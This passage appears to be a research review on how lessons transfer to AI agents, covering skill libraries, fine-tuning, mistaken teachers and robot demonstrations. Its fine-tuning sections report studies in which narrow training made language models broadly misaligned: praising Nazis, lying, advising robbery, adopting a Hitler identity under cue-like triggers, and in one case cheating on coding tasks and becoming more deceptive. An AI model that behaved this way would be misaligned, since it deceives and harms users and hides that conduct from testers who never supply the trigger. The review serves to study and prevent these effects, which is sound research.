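Feng and colleagues used two measures to explain which skills transferred. Specificity measures how closely a skill matches real tasks, while abstractness measures how evenly its relevance is spread across them. Advice to "check your work" is somewhat relevant to every task but doesn't match any closely, whereas a skill for one particular spreadsheet matches one task closely but is barely relevant to the rest. Neither measure alone predicted success, but their product did. An owner could use this product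 to screen a large collection of skills, since it can be calculated from the skills and task descriptions without running the agent, but it can't detect wrong instructions in a skill.

Demonstrations can also lead to skills that are too specific. In *SkillEarth*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extracted skills from recorded examples of agents using software to analyse satellite images. An early draft of a skill described the demonstrated plan in too much detail and was unclear about how the output of one tool should feed into the next. Their method runs each draft and revises it based on the results.

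On one of the benchmarks, when the tasks came with instructions, an agent using the resulting skills produced the exact sequence of tools in 48% of cases, compared with 35% for a rival system that used expert knowledge and fine-tuning. But the agent gave the correct answer in 27% of cases, compared with 46% for the rival. This suggests that an agent can reproduce most of a demonstrated procedure without achieving its goal.

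A teacher can also learn to give advice that transfers. In *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to coach another model by reading its attempt and writing advice. They rewarded some coaches when the advice helped on the same problem, and others when it helped on different problems. In two text-based games, the second group's advice transferred much better. The difference matters in these games because players have to discover hidden rules that hold in every level. In mathematics, the researchers found little for the advice to carry over, since each problem already included everything needed to solve it.

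### Other models and other software

Because a skill is a set of files, its owner can give it to a different model. Ni and colleagues found that doing so can be harmful even when a person wrote the skill. They tested an official spreadsheet skill from the AI company Anthropic and a version that the smaller of their two models had revised based on its own successful and failed attempts.

| Model and test | No skill | Human-written skill | Revised skill |
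|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, spreadsheet editing | 27.7% | 48.3% | 55.0% |
| Larger model, WikiTableQuestions | 21.5% | 74.7% | 77.3% |
| Larger model, HiTab | 14.4% | 41.3% | 43.8% |
| Smaller model, spreadsheet editing | 19.0% | 9.7% | 29.7% |
| Smaller model, WikiTableQuestions | 13.3% | 9.0% | 51.2% |
| Smaller model, HiTab | 19.1% | 5.3% | 41.8% |

The human-written skill helped the larger model on all three tests but hurt the smaller one on all three. Someone who tested it only with the larger model would have had no reason to expect the harm to the smaller one. The revised skill helped both models, so fitting a skill to a weaker model does not have to make it worse for a stronger one.

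*Teaching the Harness* (Liu and Wu, 2026) gives an example of how a reasonable procedure can fail with a particular agent. The agent, a small model called Qwen3-8B, had to restock every inventory item that had fallen below a set level, and the harness allowed it at most ten rounds of actions. One teacher wrote a skill with instructions to inspect the items one by one. The agent then failed every inventory task in the final test.

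A second teacher tried inventories of different sizes and found that the agent succeeded with two items but failed with five or more. It therefore wrote a skill that began by retrieving all the stock levels at once. This procedure fitted within the limit, whereas the other was correct but exceeded it. The agent succeeded in 92% of the inventory tests with the second teacher's skill and 8% without any skill.

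In the main experiment, a stronger model taught DeepSeek-V4-Flash by forming hypotheses about why it failed and testing them. A skill entered the library only if it raised the agent's success on development tasks. Over four runs, the agent's average success rate was 75.0% without skills and 86.5% with them. The average was 81.0% when the teacher saw the agent's failures but did not build a model of its weaknesses.

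When DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash exchanged libraries, each did better with its own, although the other's library still helped. With the harness choosing skills by task category, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 93.3% with its own skills, 83.3% with Gemini's and 79.2% with none. Gemini scored 93.3% with its own skills, 90.0% with DeepSeek's and 87.5% with none. Some of what the teacher wrote was therefore useful to both models, and some was specific to one. The test tasks came from the same families as the lessons, so the exchange tested transfer to another model but not to another kind of task.

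How skills were delivered also made a large difference. Qwen3-8B never opened a skill in 120 runs when it had to choose from a menu, so the library had no effect. When the harness supplied skills automatically, its success rose by 15 points. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, gained 8.3 points when it chose its own skills but lost 14.2 when the harness gave it the whole library. A poor result after teaching can therefore come from how a skill was delivered, even when its contents are sound.

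Larger models' gains from skills also depend on the harness. In Li and colleagues' tests, the same skills raised Claude Opus 4.7's success on the same tasks by 18.2 points in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but by 11.1 points in the open-source harness OpenHands. Liu and Wu's teaching method produced gains of 1.0 to 5.2 points over no skill in four production coding tools, compared with 11.5 points in their own harness.

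### How often skills help

*SkillsBench* is the broadest comparison of agents with and without skills. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from eight fields. They selected skills that contained general expertise and rejected any that gave away a task's answer. With skills, average success rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. Among the fields, the gain was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics and operations research (9.7 points), perhaps because the models already knew more of the procedures needed there.

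Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which they found that skills had no measurable effect, so the benchmark can't show how often skills make no difference. This probably raised the average gain. They also did not compare the skills with irrelevant text of the same length, so some of the gain may have come from giving the model more text.

Average success fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest falls were 7.4 points, or four extra failures in 54 runs, which could easily be chance. The run records show that some skills prescribed a needlessly complex procedure, others replaced a better method the agent would have used by default, and others directed the agent to a program it could not debug. In each case, the skill gave one correct procedure but did not include when to use it or what to do if it failed.

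Compact and standard-length skills raised success by about 20 points, while the most comprehensive ones raised it by only 0.7. Tasks with four or more skills gained about half as much as tasks with two or three, possibly because the extra skills contained conflicting advice. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the length and number of skills may not explain these results.

Earlier results from the same benchmark look worse. *SoK* (2026), a survey of skills for language model agents, reports that success fell on 16 of 84 tasks, in one case by 39.3 points. The models and tasks have since changed, so the difference doesn't show that skills have become safer. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), eight of the 87 current tasks were not in an earlier set of 86, and some of the others now have different instructions or skills.

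Skills that an agent writes for itself before attempting a task seem to be especially unreliable. In Li and colleagues' tests, these skills lowered success by 8 to 12 points on all three combinations of model and harness. Sometimes the agent never found the skill it had written. In other cases, writing the skill took effort away from the task, or the skill contained mistakes stated confidently. Ni and colleagues' models also gained little on average from skills they drafted from general knowledge, but gained much more after revising them using records of actual attempts.

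*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of learning skills from experience on 20 tasks. All of the methods did better than using no skill, but none was best across all tasks and models. They worked well on tasks with a clear, repeatable procedure but poorly on open-ended ones. Using a stronger model to write the skills did not consistently improve them.

Many tests also make retrieval easier than it would be in practice. Li and colleagues gave each task its own small folder of relevant skills, so finding them was usually not the main difficulty. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) points out that an agent may have to search a large, noisy collection and adapt a general skill not written for the task. A collection of two million skills contains many that seem relevant but are wrong for the task.

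### People teaching by conversation

There is little evidence on whether skills that people teach by conversation help with later, different tasks. In most of the experiments above, the teacher was a language model or the agent learned from its own attempts. When people wrote the skills, they wrote them in advance, without watching the agent practise or answering its questions.

*AutoSkill* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from users' conversations by turning their repeated requests, such as to avoid overly technical wording, into skills for later sessions. Users don't have to intend to teach it anything. Their requests are ambiguous in the same way as the red cubes, because someone who asks for simpler wording in three letters to customers may still want technical language in a report to engineers.

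*SkillComposer* (2026) is closer to deliberate teaching, since people program a robot in ordinary language and the system learns reusable skills as they do so. In a user study aimed at novices, participants completed tasks with both this system and a language model that only wrote code, in sessions of about 75 minutes. SkillComposer also tested its programs before using them, so a difference in success between the two would not show how much the reusable skills contributed.

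*SkillLens* (2026) helps people find and fix faults in existing skills. Its 20-person study compared it with a simpler system on measures such as task completion, time, workload and confidence. These measures show how well the tool supports the person who maintains a skill, but not whether the revised skill works on new tasks. According to the paper, improvement on the tasks used for revision is not enough to show that it does.

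A better test could use the design of *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), which gives agents five series of 100 related tasks. One agent can keep and revise its skills after each task, while the control attempts every task independently. If a person supplied the feedback in conversation, the difference between the two agents' performance on later tasks would measure how much that person's teaching had transferred.

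## Fine-tuning on narrow lessons

Fine-tuning stores a lesson in the model's weights rather than in a written skill, usually by training the model on hundreds or thousands of example answers. Most fine-tuning is batch teaching, in which someone prepares the examples in advance and the model can't ask questions or receive corrections while it learns. Fine-tuning is relevant to interactive teaching only when a developer later trains a model on recorded conversations or demonstrations, for example so that users don't have to repeat the same correction in every session.

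For each prompt *x* and example answer *y*, training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

−log *p*_θ(*y* | *x*)

where *p*_θ is the probability that the model gives to the answer. As with behavioural cloning, the loss contains nothing about what the lesson was for. A model can end up with a sentence that it can repeat but not use, or with a change in behaviour far outside the subject of the lesson.

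### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

If a user tells an assistant that Dana Reyes now runs payroll, and a developer trains the model on that sentence, the model may be able to say what Reyes does but not who runs payroll. Researchers call this the reversal curse. If the sentence is in the prompt instead, the model can usually answer both questions.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of teaching on the same material, by either fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on a set of documents or putting the documents in its prompt. For the largest sets, the prompt included only an eighth of the documents, because the model got worse with very long prompts. Most of the material used invented words, so the model could not have learned the facts before. Its scores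 without teaching confirm this, as they were at about chance on the simpler tests.

In one test, the model received documents stating that a fictional celebrity had directed a certain film, then had to pick the name that matched the description from four options. It was nearly always right when the documents were in the prompt but nearly always wrong after fine-tuning on them, although guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The training set described some other celebrities both name first and description first, so their names had already appeared as answers, and the fine-tuned model always preferred those names.

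The prompt also did better than fine-tuning on simple deductions. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning raised the score somewhat above chance, and the prompt raised it much further.

The gap was smaller in a set of 2,200 documents about 110 categories. The documents copied real facts about animals and objects but replaced the words. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals on this set. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts helped. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings can also use that fact to infer that eagles are birds. When the only fact the documents gave about a category was its parent category, both methods did poorly on the facts that followed from it.

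Fine-tuning improved a great deal when the training data included the consequences of facts as well as the facts themselves. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model read the material in its prompt and write rephrasings, reversals and deductions, which they added to the training set. The added sentences stated only what the originals already implied, yet fine-tuning on the larger set often did better than giving the model the original material in its prompt. The instructions for rephrasing specifically asked for reversals, so this result doesn't mean that fine-tuning taught the model to reverse facts. The model made the deductions while it had the material in its prompt, and fine-tuning stored the results.

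This suggests that a developer who wants to store what users have taught an agent could have the agent work out the consequences of a lesson before training on it. But the evidence comes from one family of models, and a smaller version of Gemini did worse on some tests, including the deductions, with the documents in its prompt than with fine-tuning. Invented words may also make prompting look less effective than it is. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the model's score with the documents in the prompt fell considerably.

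### A narrow lesson that spreads too far

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the lesson did not cover. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for these flaws, and the answers included them without any warning. The fine-tuned models wrote insecure code, but they also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

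Betley and colleagues used two controls. One paired the same requests with secure answers. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither control made the models broadly misaligned. The second is especially informative because only the requests differed. Their explanation is that an assistant with good intentions could have written those answers if the user wanted them for a class, but not if the user wanted working software.

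*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect outside programming. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. The wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned in every field, while matching sets of correct advice did not. When someone asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurd advice, so removing only the obvious errors would leave the more harmful examples in.

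The effect can be large. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Turner and colleagues in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers remained coherent. The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. However, when they trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive but not broadly misaligned.

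Wang and colleagues also found the damage easy to undo. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%.

### Misalignment that depends on a cue

These tests may have missed some of the misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) asked models ordinary questions with and without a cue that resembled the training data. For example, they asked how to make a quick buck and requested the answer as a Python string.

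| Training | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | "Fishing trip" instead of "road trip" | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o on helpful chats mixed with 20% insecure code | Answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 helpful chats | Answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
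| GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | Answer is for a class and "legitimate purposes only" | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The first row covers a single question, and the others average over eight. The last row qualifies Betley and colleagues' control. A legitimate purpose limited how far the lesson spread, but in GPT-4.1 it also became a trigger for misaligned answers. The effect depends on the model, since GPT-4o with the same training reached only 0.3%. The wording alone doesn't explain the result, because GPT-4.1 trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same cue.

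The cue matters when interpreting the results on mixed data. Wang and colleagues, who tested without cues, saw misalignment only when at least a quarter of the health advice or three-quarters of the code was bad. Dubiński and colleagues still found some with 5% insecure code when they asked for a Python string. Training on good examples afterwards seems to remove most of the misalignment (third row), but a developer who tests with only ordinary questions could think it had removed all of it.

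Bad examples in a prompt can also affect a model's answers on other subjects. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tests this with sets of eight examples of risky financial or sports advice, followed by questions on other subjects. Harmful content alone did not reliably produce the effect, which depended on whether the prompt framed the examples as something to continue. Teaching through a prompt instead of fine-tuning therefore does not fully prevent overgeneralisation, although the prompt's effect ends with the session.

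### Stating the reason during training

If a legitimate purpose limits the spread, a developer could add one. In inoculation prompting, every training example comes with an instruction that requests or explains the unwanted behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The developer then removes the instruction before using the model.

The usual explanation is that the instruction already makes the bad answer likely, so training on that answer changes the model's default behavior less. Suppose a model gives a certain bad answer with probability 1% normally and 90% with the instruction. The loss on that example is then about 4.6 without the instruction and 0.1 with it, so training with the instruction has much less loss to reduce.

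*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on insecure code in this way very rarely showed the broader misalignment by default. But the instruction "You are evil" easily brought it back, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. Dubiński and colleagues found that even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought it back, though the same instruction did not cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

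In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the unwanted lesson was an identity. The training data included 90 answers, all in a distinctive format, that matched details of Hitler's life, such as his favourite composer. Without inoculation, models gave Hitler as their name in 31% of tests that used the format. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them almost never gave Hitler as their name without the instruction but nearly always did with it. Some also did so when given the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters.

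A more specific instruction, which told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have, worked better. It suppressed the identity in every model, and only very similar instructions brought it back. The researchers warn against drawing a general rule from two instructions, but the difference suggests that the wording of a reason affects how broadly a model applies the lesson.

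Models seem to respond to the form of the instruction more than to its meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented word to mark the unwanted examples. Models often still gave misaligned answers when the instruction containing the word was negated or the word was replaced with English synonyms, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt revives the behaviour more strongly if it puts the model in an internal state close to the one the training instruction produced. Similarity between these internal states predicted the strength of the revival better than similarity between the texts of the prompt and the instruction.

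Instructo-Soar could connect its teacher's reason for avoiding green blocks with what it already knew about explosives. In fine-tuning data, by contrast, a reason is only more text alongside the answer, so the model can treat it as a cue, as a driving policy can treat a brake light.

Training a model on its own answers reduces the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, then gave it the original training instruction again. It produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if the wrong answers were its own, and 21.6% if they came from another model. Using a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B under a longer instruction. Some models show little of the effect to begin with. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated the trivia experiment with Qwen3-32B and found 3 misaligned answers out of 721 under harmless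 cues, consistent with the low rate Dubiński and colleagues had reported for that model and data.

### Why some lessons spread and others don't

By the size principle, 6,000 examples that all involve Python should strongly favour "write insecure code" over "cause harm in general". Evidently, either fine-tuning doesn't weigh examples that way or the model starts with a very strong prior for the broader lesson.

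Wang and colleagues looked for that preference inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find which features became more active after training on bad advice. They then artificially strengthened or weakened those features. The most influential one responded to speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

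They propose that the model learned many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a character who would give such answers. That character also behaves badly in other ways, so the model would too. The interventions are good evidence that the feature affects the model's answers. The claim that fine-tuning works by strengthening a character is a plausible reading of this evidence, but it is still a conjecture.

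In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) argues instead that narrow fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training. He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder: the base model, the model trained as an assistant, and that assistant after further training on insecure code. The base model and the insecure-code version gave similar, relatively high probabilities to an answer about wanting to kill dangerous people, while the original assistant gave it a much lower probability.

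Giordani also compared the weight changes that identical insecure code would cause under the two kinds of request. These changes often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions, which fits the finding that the purpose matters. But he subtracted a mean before comparing them, and if he took that mean over both sets together, the subtraction would make the two sets look opposed. He does not claim that the comparison proves his explanation.

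Loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues produced equally strong misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Both accounts could be partly right, since removing an assistant's habits might make other characters more likely.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the course of training to look for a model that learned the narrow lesson equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong example, which suggests that a broad solution is easier to reach than a narrow one, although a different search might have succeeded. They could also use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict which questions it would later answer badly, so the model's state before fine-tuning seems to influence where a lesson spreads.

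This suggests one explanation for both emergent misalignment and the reversal curse. A lesson may spread when strengthening something the model already has makes all the example answers more likely. With a fictional director's name, the model has nothing like that to strengthen, so it stores the sentence in the form it was given. The idea fits both sets of results, but none of these experiments tested it on both. There is stronger evidence that developers can change the scope of a lesson. Adding written consequences widened it, and changing the stated purpose of identical answers narrowed it, at least on questions without a cue.

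### Which demonstrations to train an agent on

The same uncertainty applies to recordings of an agent at work, which contain habits as well as solutions. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the best agent provides the best recordings for training. They used tasks in a computer terminal, where an agent types commands and reads the output. They built the tasks from questions on the programming site Stack Overflow and had four teacher models solve the same 8,100 tasks. They then fine-tuned two smaller student models on each teacher's recordings.

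| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Actions preceded by a relevant check | 8-billion-parameter student | 32-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 2.5% | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 7.3% | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 13.4% | 10.5% | 20.6% |

The scores are success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of terminal tasks. Without this training, the students scored 2.5% and 3.4%. Elsewhere, the paper reports a score of 62.9% for Claude itself, which would still be the highest.

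Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to DeepSeek often looking at a file before changing it, while Claude tended to go straight to the solution. A student model that copies Claude's commands but lacks Claude's knowledge may edit a file after guessing its contents wrongly.

The most convincing evidence comes from changing a single teacher's behaviour. When the researchers told Claude to inspect the relevant files first, the share of its actions with a relevant check rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and the larger student's score rose from about 15% to 19.5%. They also kept DeepSeek's checks visible in the recordings but stopped training the student to produce some of them. The student's score fell from 20.6% to 17.2% when it was not trained to produce checks relevant to later actions, and to 19.7% when the same number of other checks were left out of training instead.

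Among DeepSeek's successful attempts at the same hard tasks, the shortest recordings produced slightly better students than the longest, so length alone did not make a recording better. Training on 2,500 failed attempts by DeepSeek brought the larger student to 16.1%, about the same as training on 8,100 successful ones by Claude. The smaller student reached only 3.5% with the failed attempts, so it may have been less able to separate useful habits from bad solutions.

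The Terminal-Bench tasks were new to the students, but the gains are fairly near transfer because the researchers wrote the training tasks in the same format as the test and used the same harness for both. The scores don't show whether a habit of checking files would help an agent that shops online or controls a robot.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured transfer of that kind in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, though their agents learned by reinforcement learning instead of from demonstrations. They trained an agent in one of five text environments and tested it in all five. A 7-billion-parameter model's score rose by an average of 41 points in its training environment and 3.4 points in the others.

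Some habits did carry over. Training on a question-answering task with a search engine raised the agent's score in an online shop from 28.6 to 47.1, apparently because it had learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request. But training in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, lowered the shop score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent had come to depend on the list, which the shop did not provide.

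## Inconsistent and mistaken teachers

A lesson can also fail to transfer because the teacher made a mistake. Most of the experiments described so far avoided this problem. Park and colleagues' simulated teacher never stated a false rule, and Kirk and Laird wrote Rosie's scripts so that no word had two meanings. But people who teach in ordinary conversation make errors, leave things out and change their minds.

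Four situations can make a teacher look unreliable, and each needs a different remedy. Suppose someone is teaching a robot to carry a tray past a table to the kitchen.

| Situation | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | The teacher presses "wrong" but meant "right" | Combining several judgements of the same action |
| Lasting misconception | The teacher believes the short route is blocked and always rejects it | Checking against something other than the same teacher |
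| Several valid ways | The teacher passes the table on the left one day and on the right the next | Keeping the ways apart |
| Feedback that depends on progress | The teacher praises a slow route at first and criticises it later | Comparing the feedback with what the robot was doing at the time |

An agent that applies the wrong remedy for inconsistent or mistaken teaching can do worse than one that applies none. For example, averaging demonstrations removes random errors, but if a robot has seen routes around both sides of a table, averaging them steers it into the table.

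### Slips

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), designed a method for slips. Their agent learns a game by trial and error and sometimes receives a "right" or "wrong" from a teacher. The method assumes that the teacher knows the best action but that each judgement reaches the agent correctly only with probability *C*. If *d* is the number of "right" judgements minus the number of "wrong" ones for an action, the probability that the action is right is

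*C*^*d* / (*C*^*d* + (1 − *C*)^*d*)

With *C* = 0.8, two net approvals give a probability of 0.94, one gives 0.80 and none gives 0.50. With *C* = 0.55, two net approvals give only 0.60, so the agent needs many more judgements before it can rely on them. At *C* = 0.5 the teacher is guessing, and the probability stays at 0.50 however many judgements the teacher gives.

The agent then multiplies these probabilities by those from its own experience of the game. The teacher's view dominates if the agent has learned little by itself, and the agent's experience dominates if the teacher has rarely commented.

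Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher. When the teacher commented on half the actions and was right 80% of the time, policy shaping scored 0.22 on Frogger, on a scale where 0 is the same agent without feedback. A rival method that turned each judgement into a bonus for the action scored 0.09. On Pac-Man, policy shaping scored 0.13 and the rival scored 0.25. The main advantage of policy shaping appeared when feedback was barely better than chance. It then performed about as well as the agent without feedback, while the rival methods sometimes prevented learning altogether.

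The agent has to know or guess *C*. When the true value was 0.8 and the agent assumed 0.55, it gained almost nothing from the teacher. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in these two games, but it is risky when feedback is rare, because the agent treats a single mistake by the teacher as proof.

An agent can instead estimate *C* as it learns. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) tested this in Pac-Man with eight simulated trainers whose reliability ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. The agent learned faster when it estimated each trainer's reliability than when it assumed a fixed value for all. Once the agent knows that a trainer is always wrong, that trainer is as useful as one who is always right. With *C* = 0.2, for example, two approvals lower the probability that an action is right to 0.06.

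An agent can't tell whether a trainer is right from that trainer's judgements alone, since someone who is always wrong is just as consistent as someone who is always right. It needs to compare the judgements with a reward or with those of other trainers. Many household tasks have no reward that a robot can read, so for those it needs other trainers.

### Why counting fails for misconceptions

The formula treats each judgement as independent, so a teacher who misjudges an action once is no more likely to misjudge it again. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) note in a footnote to *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that this is only an approximation, because a person may well repeat the same mistake.

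If a teacher's slips are random and each judgement has a 0.8 chance of being right (*C* = 0.8), the teacher approves the same wrong action five times in a row only once in about 3,000 cases. After five approvals, the agent is therefore 99.9% sure that the action is right. But a teacher with a misconception will approve the same wrong action every time. If the teacher is wrong about one action in five and always repeats the same judgement, the agent should stay 80% sure that the action is right, however many times the teacher approves it.

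The agent's own experience may not be enough to correct a teacher's repeated mistakes. Suppose there are two possible actions, and experience gives the wrong one a probability of 1%. Multiplying in the feedback from five mistaken approvals raises that probability to about 91%. A second teacher helps more than repetition. If the second teacher's mistakes are independent of the first's, agreement between them raises the probability that they are right from 0.80 to 0.94. Two people who learned the task from each other probably share some misconceptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

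A teacher's misconception can also spread to similar situations. In the original method each judgement applies to one action in one exact situation, which limits both the damage from a mistaken judgement and the benefit of a correct one. Griffith and colleagues left transfer between tasks to future work. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replaced the table of judgements with a neural network that extends them to similar situations. In simulation this matched or beat the alternatives on average. The network would presumably extend mistaken judgements in the same way.

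### Students who teach SimStudent

School students still learning algebra are a good source of real misconceptions. In several studies, they taught SimStudent by answering "yes" or "no" to the steps it tried. SimStudent has no equivalent of *C*. Matsuda, Keiser and colleagues (2010) explain in *Learning by Teaching SimStudent* that a step counts as correct if the student approves it, whether or not it is mathematically correct.

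A mistaken "yes" makes SimStudent look for a rule that covers a wrong step, and a mistaken "no" makes it rule out a correct one. If it then asks for a demonstration, a student who can't solve the equation may enter another wrong step. If a student approves a step on one equation and rejects the same step on a similar one, SimStudent has to find some difference between the equations to explain the contradiction, and any accidental difference it picks becomes a condition for using the rule.

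Some of the 12 students in the 2010 study had trouble because inventing an equation is easier than solving one. One student made 3x + 5 = 17 by starting from 4, multiplying by 3 and adding 5, but he couldn't solve equations by working backwards when he didn't know the starting number. Students whose own algebra improved most tended to copy equations from the worked examples and the quiz, and were more likely to teach the steps correctly.

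In *Shallow learning as a pathway for successful learning* (Matsuda, Yarzebinski and colleagues, 2012), SimStudent made an average of 3.3 errors per problem, and the students caught 2.3 of them. This suggests that students approved about one wrong step per problem, which could enter SimStudent's memory as a correct example.

The 2012 analysis also separates harm to the taught task from harm to transfer. In one classroom study the students' aim was to get SimStudent through a quiz, which had the same equations every time. Nineteen SimStudents passed. Matsuda and colleagues then gave each of them ten new quizzes with the same types of equation but different numbers:

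| New quizzes passed, out of ten | SimStudents |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| One | 1 |
| All ten | 7 |

All 19 looked equally well taught on the original quiz, but 12 had rules that failed on new numbers. One had learned the shallow division rule that loses the minus sign. The original quiz didn't expose this because its way of solving those equations always happened to leave a positive number where the sign would have been lost.

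This rule can come from teaching that contains no mistakes, so the result is clearer evidence of harm from narrow lessons than from wrong ones. Students whose SimStudent passed the quiz had reused 95% of the quiz problems it failed as teaching problems, compared with 59% for the other students. This was a sensible way to pass a quiz whose problems stayed the same. In a later study, the quiz used new numbers each time, and no SimStudent passed. However, those students were mostly younger, so the change of quiz may not explain the whole difference.

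Students can also teach too narrowly by choosing easy problems. *Learning by Teaching SimStudent* (Matsuda, Yarzebinski and colleagues, 2011) describes a classroom experiment in which the quiz tested equations with x on both sides, but 58% of the equations students taught were simpler. The software recorded whether students' feedback was correct but never told them, so a student with a misconception had little chance to discover it.

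There is some evidence that wrong feedback itself affects learning. *Cognitive anatomy of tutor learning* (2013) found across three classroom studies that SimStudent learned better from students whose feedback and demonstrations were more accurate. But the choice of problems also mattered, and students who know more algebra are probably better at both choosing problems and giving accurate help. A cleaner test would give copies of SimStudent the same problems, insert a set number of mistaken judgements, and compare scores on the taught equations and on new ones. It should include both scattered errors and a single mistake repeated throughout, because the repeated mistake may harm transfer much more at the same error rate.

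### Several valid ways

A teacher who accepts only one good method can mislead an agent about the others. Cederborg and colleagues found this when they compared 26 people with a simulated teacher in Pac-Man. The simulated teacher judged moves against one strategy that always won and criticised any move that departed from it, including moves that would have won another way.

Everyone judged the same recorded games, and the agent then used the judgements while it learned. Its average score over 1,000 games was:

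| Source of the judgements | Smaller gain from teaching (board 2) | Larger gain from teaching (board 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

The agent did better with people's judgements, although the method assumed people would be wrong 30% of the time. Cederborg and colleagues suggest people didn't discourage alternative ways of winning. The agent played on the same boards the teachers had judged, so the scores measure how fast it learned the taught task, not transfer.

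People also gave no judgement about 30% of the time, and their silence could mean that they approved, disapproved or had missed the move. When the researchers told them that Pac-Man would treat silence as approval, the scores fell to 447 and 371, about the same as with the simulated teacher. Telling them that silence would count as criticism hardly changed the scores.

Demonstrations cause trouble when they combine methods that work well separately. Suppose that half the recordings steer 30 degrees left around the table and half steer 30 degrees right. A policy that always steers 30 degrees left has an average squared error of (0² + 60²)/2 = 1,800, while one that goes straight ahead has an error of 30² = 900. Training that minimises squared error therefore produces a policy that goes straight into the table. Recording more of both routes doesn't help, and a 60–40 split only moves the result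 6 degrees towards the more common route.

A policy can avoid this if it represents both routes as separate possibilities and picks one. It also has to stick to that route, because a policy that picks again at every step may swerve left and right until it reaches the table. Predicting several actions at once, as most recent robot models do, makes this switching less frequent.

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), which introduced the robomimic benchmark, Ajay Mandlekar, Danfei Xu and colleagues compared training on 200 demonstrations from one skilled operator with training on 300 from six operators of varying skill. When the task was to fit a square nut over a peg, the success rate of plain behavioural cloning fell from about 79% with the skilled operator to 53% with the group. With a network that remembered recent observations, it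 fell only from 84% to 78%. Memory may help because the last few movements show which method the current attempt is following. Because the six operators differed in both skill and method, the comparison can't separate the effect of clumsy demonstrations from that of good but incompatible ones.

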